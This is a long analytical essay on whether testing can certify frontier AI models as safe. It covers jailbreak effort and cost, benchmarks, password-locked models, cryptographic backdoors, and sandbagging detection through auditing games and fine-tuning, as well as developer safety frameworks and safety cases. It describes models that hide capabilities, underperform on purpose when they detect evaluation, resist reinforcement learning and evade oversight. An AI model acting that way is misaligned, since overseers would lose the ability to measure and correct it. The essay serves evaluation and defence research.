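By December 2025 the team had broken every model it had tried. A certifier who knows that a model took seven hours to break has an estimate of the effort required, but also proof that the model can be broken. Each figure comes from one team with two years of practice, and Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". A second team might need one hour or 50. The certifier could learn more by having several teams work independently and reporting the share that succeeded within 10, 20 and 40 hours.

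Expert work can cost much less than automated search. At an assumed $100 an hour, seven hours of work cost $700, a twentieth of FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of automated search against the best-protected models it tested. Claude Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet the Institute had found a way to get single offensive-security answers from it within a few hours. Getting single answers is much easier than covering 75% of a domain, but the comparison still suggests that making undirected search expensive gives little protection against an expert who adapts.

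### A fixed list of attacks

Testing models against a standard list of attacks takes fewer resources and makes comparisons easier. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published one in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then under each of eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under the attacks.

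The attacks were single prompts prepared in advance and not adapted to the model's answers. The 18.65% is also an average over attacks, and an attacker can choose the more effective ones. The most effective category produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, almost twice the overall rate, while the weakest categories produced them 12% to 15% of the time. An attacker who tried all eleven categories on the same request would succeed at least as often as with the best one alone.

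Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have detected the attacks or failed to follow the altered requests, or the grader may have misjudged their responses. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If a model is safe only because it can't follow a complicated prompt, a more capable successor could be unsafe.

The grader's errors are a serious problem for the absolute unsafe-response rates. Checked against human labels, the grader passed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the grader would then report 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were acceptable. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise and intend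 the benchmark mainly for relative grades.

One of their grades does use an absolute threshold. A model is "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses violate the standard. With 264 requests and eleven attacks, each model gives 2,904 responses under attack. Even if none of them violated the standard, the upper bound on the true violation rate would be 0.103%, slightly too high to show that the model meets the threshold. For the unattacked requests alone, the bound would be 1.1%. The grade therefore describes the test result, not the true rate, and a certifier who wanted to rely on it would need more requests.

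### Whose price, and for how long?

The easiest objection to answer is that prices fall. As with the cost of extracting personal data, the certificate can have an expiry date, and it can state the effort in queries or expert hours as well as money. Better methods are harder to plan for, because they can also reduce the number of hours needed. Davies notes that the Institute's attackers have come up with more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress.

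A more serious difficulty is that attackers can share what they find. Only the first attacker pays for the search, and if 1,000 people use the result, $14,200 comes to about $14 each. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI test, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill needed only the few minutes it takes to find and copy a prompt, and they succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time.

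The effort needed to find a jailbreak still has some value as a measure when attackers share what they find. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can block a technique once it learns of it, so making jailbreaks hard to find delays attackers if the developer reacts quickly. A certifier could ask how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak and how long the developer usually takes to block one. When the weights are public, old copies stay vulnerable permanently, and the difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects people only until somebody publishes one.

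The price also depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's dollar figures assume someone who already has its toolkit, and they count only the charges for using the model, not the work of building the toolkit or the risk that the developer notices and closes the account. So $58 is too low for an amateur starting from nothing, though it may be too high for an expert, since most of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked. A government laboratory could easily afford $14,200. It would be limited by skilled people's time instead, so a threshold in dollars would offer no reassurance against that kind of attacker.

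## Can testing rule out a capability that the model hides?

Suppose a developer trains a model to explain how to make a nerve agent only if the prompt contains a particular 12-character password, chosen at random from 64 symbols. There are 64¹² possible passwords, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. An evaluator who sends a billion prompts, each with a random guess, has about a 2 in 10 trillion chance of finding the right one. At ten million guesses a day, the search would take more than a trillion years on average, but anyone who already has the password would get the instructions every time.

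When a model hides a capability behind a password, an evaluator might test a billion random guesses and never see the capability. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of three in a billion on the chance that another random guess would reveal it. This bound doesn't apply to someone who has the password. The evaluator also can't find the password by gradually improving a guess, as an attacker can with a jailbreak that half works, because a partly correct password gets the same refusal as a completely wrong one.

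Locks made by ordinary training may be less exact, because models tend to treat similar prompts alike. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answers otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the training prompts with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." Without those examples, a model might have learned to unlock for any odd sentence, and an evaluator could have found the lock by accident.

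### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no efficient program can find by querying the model. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on these one-way functions.

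In their running example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm could plant a backdoor like this:

1. It creates a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures.
2. Beside the real model, it adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision.

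The firm can then sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The bank would have to forge a digital signature to trigger the backdoor without the secret key. Reading the model's code might reveal the extra component, but would not help the bank find an input that triggers it. Even collecting altered applications from other customers would not help the bank make a new one.

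Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for much simpler models. A trainer who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the other assumes the same about sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

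Both results concern classifiers and a trainer who cheats on purpose. They do not imply that ordinary training creates backdoors, or that a backdoor in a large language model could go undetected by an evaluator with access to the weights. However, the signature method would probably work on language models too, because it adds a separate component and leaves the original model unchanged. An evaluator who can only send queries therefore can't rule out a deliberately planted backdoor, however many queries they send. A certificate that covers such backdoors needs evidence about how the developer trained the model, much as aviation regulators want evidence about how a manufacturer developed its software.

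Attackers more commonly plant a backdoor by adding examples of the trigger to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who does only this cannot get cryptographic protection. The model learns to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by rerunning the training. If a trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's own training can't install it. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

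This is of limited help to a certifier. Kaneko's defender has the weights and already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident, whereas an evaluator facing an unknown password has no examples. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

OpenAI's October 2026 proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false does not rule out the one-way functions that the backdoor proofs assume. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes an amount of time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm's running time for n variables is about 2 raised to the power n log log n ÷ √(log n), leaving out constants, and the algorithm gives nothing new for many other hard problems. That running time is less than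 exponential but still grows faster than any polynomial, and one-way functions only have to resist attacks that run in polynomial time.

The other result, from Anthropic, is a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The new attack does not affect Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, which relies on arbitrary lattices that need not have special structure. The panel also mentions attacks by ordinary computers that build on OpenAI's proof, but these too apply to structured lattices. Neither source reports an attack on sparse PCA.

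### When one strategy governs every answer

A model is sandbagging if it performs below its ability on an evaluation, either strategically or because somebody trained it to. A developer might cause this by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives the example of shallow "unlearning", which is training that is meant to remove dangerous knowledge but only hides it.

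Sandbagging undermines the statistics of clean results because the answers are no longer independent. Let h be the chance that a capable model hides its capability throughout the test, and let q be the chance per response that it shows the capability if it isn't hiding. The probability that a capable model gives n clean responses is

h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at h. A model without the capability always passes, so a clean result can't reduce the odds that the model is capable to less than h times what they were before testing.

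Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous skill. If it does, the certifier thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides the skill throughout testing, and otherwise expects it to show the skill in 1% of responses. After 1,000 responses with no sign of the skill, the chance that the model has it falls from 10% to 5.3%. Another million such responses would leave it at 5.3%, because by then a model that has the skill is almost certainly hiding it. Kaur reaches the same conclusion from information theory. If a model settles on one policy when it infers that it is being tested, all its answers together can't carry more information than that one choice, so thousands of trials may provide no more evidence than one.

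A model that hides a skill only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved differently under evaluation or adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems. A model that can recognise tests may still do its best on them, but a certifier can no longer assume that its answers in a test are typical of its answers to users.

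Disguising real test scenarios better might help, but the evaluator can also exploit the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that gives a model harmless tasks, either alone or with a note presenting them as part of the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery", a fictional test of dangerous capability. The researchers also train the model on made-up documents that support the story. A lower score with the note would suggest sandbagging. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's true ability in advance, because the score without the note provides the comparison.

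This would not catch a model that hides a skill in both conditions. A password-locked model, for example, hides the skill whenever the prompt lacks the password, so it doesn't need to recognise tests.

### Positive controls

Before relying on a clean result, a certifier should know how often the same procedure finds the capability when it is there. A positive control is a model known to have the capability, which the red team attacks in the same way as the model under test. Let q₁ be the probability that one campaign elicits the behaviour from a capable model, and q₀ the probability that it appears to do so from an acceptable one. After n independent clean campaigns, Kaur's likelihood ratio is

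Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean campaign multiplies the odds of the capability by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. A certifier who initially gave the capability a 50% probability would lower it to 10% after one clean campaign, 1.2% after two and 0.14% after three. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as one such campaign.

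A high q₁ is of little use if q₀ is also high. A red-teamer who pastes most of a dangerous protocol into the prompt and asks for the missing line may "succeed" against almost any model, even one that knows no dangerous biology, so a failure with this method is mostly luck.

| Chance of success against a capable model (q₁) | Chance of success against an acceptable model (q₀) | One clean campaign divides the odds by | Three clean campaigns divide them by |
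|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 729 |
| 61% | 10% | 2.3 | 12 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

Kaur's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative, and such figures are hard to measure well. If a red team broke the positive control in nine campaigns out of ten, the best estimate of q₁ would be 90%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 61%. At 61%, three clean campaigns would divide the odds by 12 instead of 729.

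The control also has to resemble the model under test. Kaur warns that if the tested model behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated, a rate measured on the control will be too high. A control that answers openly shows only that the prompts and the grader work. To learn whether a procedure can find a hidden capability, the red team needs a control that hides one. Password-locked models are useful for this because their makers can use the password to check that the capability is still there.

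### An auditing game with locked models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested methods for detecting sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team that didn't know how they had been trained had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two models, code-named Cedar and Oak and both made from Llama-3.3-70B, were sandbagging. The other three were not, but had distracting habits or other odd features. One of these was a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look larger.

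In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and cleared only Cedar, which was a sandbagger.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to copy the output probabilities of a weaker model, which made its mistakes look like honest ones. Reading transcripts had exposed one of the two sandbaggers in an easier practice game, where they had learned from instructions to underperform. Prompting was also misleading, because some prompts, including ones that seemed irrelevant to the task, improved honest models more than they improved Cedar.

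Measurements of Cedar's internal activations suggested deception across many tasks. The blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them, partly because the same measurements flagged harmless habits in other models, such as using too many double negatives.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task, it took one correct worked answer from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and repeatedly trained the model being tested on it. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password, and the team now identified Cedar as sandbagging. But the team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles where Oak was sandbagging, and wrongly cleared it. Overall, the team judged two of the five models correctly. The researchers later found that training on one worked answer would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by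 about 35 percentage points.

These results support training as a way to bring out hidden skills, but the sample is tiny. If a method works on two sandbaggers out of two, its true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. Counting the two from the practice game as successes would raise that lower bound only to 47%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few for statistical guarantees. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

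### Why training can succeed where prompting fails

In the password example, a billion prompts were almost useless because the evaluator had to find the right input. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, avoids this problem by changing the weights. If the model already has the knowledge, the evaluator may be able to make it use that knowledge without finding the password. Taylor and colleagues note that the 2024 password-locking research also found that a few examples were effective.

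The training examples have to match the hidden skill, though. Training Oak on a reasoning task improved it by about seven points on that task and not at all on the hacking puzzles. Training on a different task worked much better for Cedar, which sandbagged on many tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either one. An evaluator who is afraid to train a model on real weapons questions, and uses ordinary chemistry questions instead, could therefore miss sandbagging that is limited to weapons questions.

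Sometimes nobody can write a good example answer, particularly for open-ended research. Evaluators could instead use reinforcement learning, which lets a model try many answers and rewards the good ones. But it can only reward answers the model gives. If a sandbagging model gives a good answer once in a million tries, a training run with 100,000 tries has a 90% chance of never seeing one. *Exploration Hacking* reports that models made to deliberately underperform did resist reinforcement learning in this way. A low score after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a low score after training on correct answers, unless the same procedure has worked on a positive control that resists it.

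*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes replacing a small part of a locked model's internal activations with values from an honest version of the model. This worked as well as fine-tuning on the models tested. If both methods recover the same skill, the model probably already had it, since replacing a few internal values can hardly teach a model chemistry. But an evaluator of a real model may have no honest version to copy from, and the method fails against circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's activations when a forbidden topic comes up.

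These methods also need access to the weights, so they don't help an evaluator who can only send queries. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that fine-tuning already brings out hidden skills when evaluators have that access. It also warns that a bad actor could use its account of how sandbagging works to train models that resist unlocking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which tests another way of intervening inside the model, calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach and uses it as a strong baseline.

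### Was the knowledge hidden, or did the training supply it?

When a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may already have had the skill, or the training may have taught it. Taylor and colleagues' tests included tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way. After seeing one winning game, most models won almost every time by repeating its moves, so the improvement came from what they had just learned rather than from a hidden ability.

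The honest models also improved on other tasks. One gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions, and another gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. Part of this may come from the blue team's practice of keeping the highest-scoring stage of training, since the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the improvement. Testing the chosen version on new questions would give a fairer figure. Oak's result is also ambiguous, because its password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the 35-point rise from training can't simply measure how much it had been hiding.

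The difference between a hidden capability and an absent one matters most when comparing unlearning with filtering the training data. Unlearning starts with a model that has the dangerous knowledge. Both methods can produce a model that fails every question about pathogens. If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, the result is something like a locked model whose password is unknown, and a little training may restore the knowledge. A model trained on well-filtered data would have to learn the facts from whatever the attacker supplies.

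An evaluator can try to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge by splitting the test questions into two groups. Suppose a model scores 25% on 200 four-choice questions about pathogens, which is what guessing would give. The evaluator trains it on the answers to 100 of them and tests it on the other 100. If the score on the second group jumps to 70%, the training must have brought out knowledge the model already had, provided that the answers to the first group don't give away those to the second. If the model improves only on the first group, the training probably taught it those answers. This still wouldn't prove that the model lacks the other knowledge, because it might hide that knowledge in a way that training on the first group doesn't undo.

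A model known to lack the knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data as in *Deep Ignorance*, could also serve as a negative control. If the same fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score by 40 points and a similar filtered model's score by five, most of the unlearned model's gain is likely to be recovered knowledge. Without such a comparison, the evaluator can't tell how much of the lost ability has come back, as with the DNA model Evo 2.

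An attacker may also be able to get around filtering by pasting the missing facts into the prompt and asking the model to reason about them, which fine-tuning tests won't reveal. A certificate that a model lacks some knowledge should therefore not state that the model would be useless to someone who already has the documents.

### When fine-tuning gives a credible ceiling

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible, test it, and treat the score as an estimate of the most anyone else could get out of it. This is reasonable if the developer tries at least as hard as a serious attacker would. The fine-tuning should use examples of the dangerous tasks themselves, match the attacker's likely data and computing budget, and continue until the score stops rising. The same procedure should also have recovered capabilities that other people had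 deliberately hidden in several models, using more than one method of hiding them.

If the training teaches the model something new, the estimate may overstate what the model knew before, but for a safety certificate an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. An attacker with the weights and the same examples could train the model in the same way, so the higher score is the relevant one. The higher score may still exaggerate the danger of releasing this model if the same examples would improve other models as much, and anyone can already download those models. The developer can check by giving one of them identical training.

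The estimate can also be too low. An attacker may have better examples than the developer, or a training method that nobody has invented yet. Taylor and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's answers can disrupt the way it works through a problem, and this alone might lower its score. A dishonest trainer could also block fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same outputs as before but ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged. An evaluator should therefore confirm that the training can teach the model something harmless. If it can't, the test has failed, and a low score on the dangerous task doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

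If users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, its fine-tuned score may be far above what they could get by prompting. A high score rules out a claim of inability, so the developer has to defend the model by its refusals and filters, though the score doesn't prove that those safeguards are weak. A low score is more useful because it also applies to an insider who might know a password that unlocks the capability. Outside evaluators therefore have a good reason to insist on being able to fine-tune a model, even when ordinary users never will.

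## What do AI developers and AI laws require at present?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy and describes their shared aim as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, these voluntary frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

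Neither the laws nor the three leading developers' frameworks give a threshold below which the probability of a dangerous behaviour counts as negligible. The current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules.

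| Text | Wording of the standard | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm | Quality of the argument |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Sufficiency |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels", with "safety margins" | Acceptability, plus "rule out" for capabilities |
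| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | Acceptability, plus "rule out" for one capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Acceptability, as the developer defines it |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Originally, no "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Reasonableness, later amended towards disclosure |

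### "Sufficient", "acceptable" and "reasonable"

Under OpenAI's framework, one claim staff can make for a safeguard is that malicious users "cannot elicit the necessary capability". For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. The framework doesn't give a number for this threshold, which is set for each release. It does use the word "negligible", but in describing how to measure what a model can do. OpenAI tests a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", so that refusals don't hide the model's capabilities.

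OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 text contains no standard for safeguards at that level and commits OpenAI only to halt further development until the company has specified one.

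Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability levels the company lists. If the model does reach one, safeguards must reduce the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, but the company doesn't specify a probability. To decide what is acceptable, its reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have misused similar models and what other companies already offer.

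OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. At Anthropic, the board and a separate trust must approve a risk report if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

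Comparing a model with its competitors makes sense for estimating how much harm its release adds to the world, but it is awkward for certifying that the model cannot be made to do something. A model could fail in March and pass in June because a less protected competitor had appeared, even though the probability of eliciting a pathogen protocol from the first model had not changed.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Under the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, they decide what level of risk is acceptable and allow a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. METR (2025) has published a template, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with a section for the developer to fill in with this "risk acceptance determination". The European data-protection board's test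 for personal data is just as vague about numbers, but a public authority decides whether the developer has met it.

OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and from loss of control over a model. Its Frontier Governance Framework gives figures for severity but not for probability. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same estimate of likelihood could therefore refer to very different events under the two documents.

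New York's RAISE Act came closest to the language of the negligence cases. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the act prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that wording by weighing the danger against the cost of preventing it, as Lord Reid did. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

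### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had clearly ruled out that its earlier models could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It could not clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed the company to release a model only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

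OpenAI says it has taken the same approach, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Google DeepMind uses similar wording to define one of its capability levels. A model reaches that level if it can work out enough about its situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

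Suppose a developer has to add safeguards if more than 5% of expert campaigns can get dangerous help from a model, and one of ten test campaigns succeeds. At 95% confidence in each direction, the true rate could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 39%, so nobody has shown whether it is above or below 5%. The developer can leave the safeguards off if they are required only once someone has shown that the rate is above 5%, but has to add them if they are required until someone has shown that it is not.

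The second rule also changes a developer's incentive to test. Under the first, a developer that runs few tests is unlikely to prove that its model needs safeguards. Under the second, a developer that thinks the safeguards are unnecessary has a reason to pay for the tests, because ten clean campaigns would still leave an upper bound of 26%, and it would need 59 to get below 5%.

"Rule out" is still imprecise without a number, because a test can only rule out rates above some level, and none of the three companies has published that level. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help to rule out a dangerous capability, but it also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. These statements are in some tension, because a lower bound can't rule anything out by itself. The safety margin has to cover whatever elicitation missed, and OpenAI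 does not say how wide that margin is. For models that may be sandbagging, the Preparedness Framework suggests using a "conservative upper bound" on their true performance, which is closer to what a certifier needs.

The burden of proof also shifts only for the decision about whether a model needs stronger safeguards. For the decision about whether those safeguards are good enough, the standard goes back to words like "sufficiently". The company also judges its own work. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders accept or reject it.

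### What replaced it at Anthropic

A rule of this kind stops distinguishing between models once they are all too capable for anyone to rule out the danger. By early 2026, Anthropic was having this problem with a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

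Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to keep or improve the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025 for known types of chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would probably include a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

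Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. The recommendation for well-resourced teams trying to design new weapons is that they should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" the model. Both recommendations use the word "reliably", so a technique that works once in a hundred tries might not count against the developer, even though a patient attacker could still use it.

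A developer that wants to release a model must still make a strong argument that it is safe, but the consequences of failing to do so have weakened. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy requires a delay in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be true, but it is a reason to release a model despite a risk that is not negligible.

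Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. This goal is unusual because outsiders could in principle check it. It sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. But if the team met the goal and then found no jailbreaks in a model, that result would carry more weight, because the team would have a record of finding what others found.

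### Safety cases

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case when no single test can show whether a model is safe. Google DeepMind (2025) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how severe risks from a model's dangerous capabilities have been reduced to an acceptable level. The company's current framework requires one before the wide release of any model that reaches a critical capability level.

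Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals is a published example about inability. In outline, it depends on three claims:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would have to understand its own situation and act without its overseers noticing.
2. A model able to do both well enough in real use would also succeed on a set of simpler tests.
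3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not succeed on those tests when it was trying to.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Test results are direct evidence only for the third claim, and even then someone has to show that the model wasn't sandbagging. The second claim is hard to check because nobody has a positive control for this kind of harm.

Doubts about the separate claims add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of three claims, the whole argument could be as little as 85% likely to hold. These doubts also limit how low the overall probability of a behaviour can be, even if it is very rare in tests. Suppose tests put the chance of a behaviour at no more than one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the tests are irrelevant to real use, in which case the behaviour has a 10% chance of occurring. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, and more trials would hardly change it because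 almost all of it comes from the chance that the tests are irrelevant.

A safety case for blocking misuse works differently, because it can hold even if one of its claims fails. OpenAI lists three claims that a developer might combine: users cannot get past the refusals, monitors catch those who do before they cause too much harm, and only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring is particularly useful against an attacker who needs many attempts. If each attempt carries an independent 1% chance that the developer notices and closes the account, someone who needs 300 attempts has only about a 5% chance of finishing. Monitoring loses this advantage if the attacker can open new accounts, or can develop the jailbreak on a similar model and use only the finished version on the monitored one, so the safety case has to address both possibilities.

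### What recent reports contain

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the team received access on 26 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. The team tested several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards and one with the external filters off but the model's own refusals in place.

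An early variant of the version without external filters rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test set. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, presumably because the filters blocked the requests. Testing only the finished product would have missed that one of its two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, was barely working.

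Calculating an upper bound on the failure rate from "refused every request" requires knowing the number of requests. With 50 independent requests the bound would be 5.8%, and with 500 it would be 0.6%. For biological weapons, Gray Swan estimated a 2.9% chance that a single attack on the same model succeeds. A model that failed that often would still refuse 24 requests in a row about half the time. Gray Swan counted attacks, which are harder to resist than plain requests, so the two findings are compatible.

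OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and which OpenAI calls exploratory. That label is sensible, because a test of this size can suggest that a capability exists but can't show that it is absent. Even if a model failed on all 21 results, its chance of success on another experiment could be as high as 13%. If results from the same academic tend to be alike, the effective number of trials could be nearer seven, which would raise the figure to 35%.

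OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, illustrates how much a developer now tests. It reports separate evaluations for fixed jailbreaks and for attacks that unfold over several turns, as well as tests of whether the model exploits a planted weakness. Two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also examined the model's alignment. OpenAI also used deployment simulation, which it had previously tried on ChatGPT conversations, to forecast misaligned behaviour in its own staff's use of its coding tool, Codex. Unlike a statement that risk is "sufficiently minimized", a forecast can be checked against what happens later.

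Some developers publish figures that let readers calculate a bound. In Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, the filters missed three of the 410 exploit-writing runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.9% on the miss rate. The bound applies to runs like those tested, and an attacker trying to get past the filters might succeed much more often.

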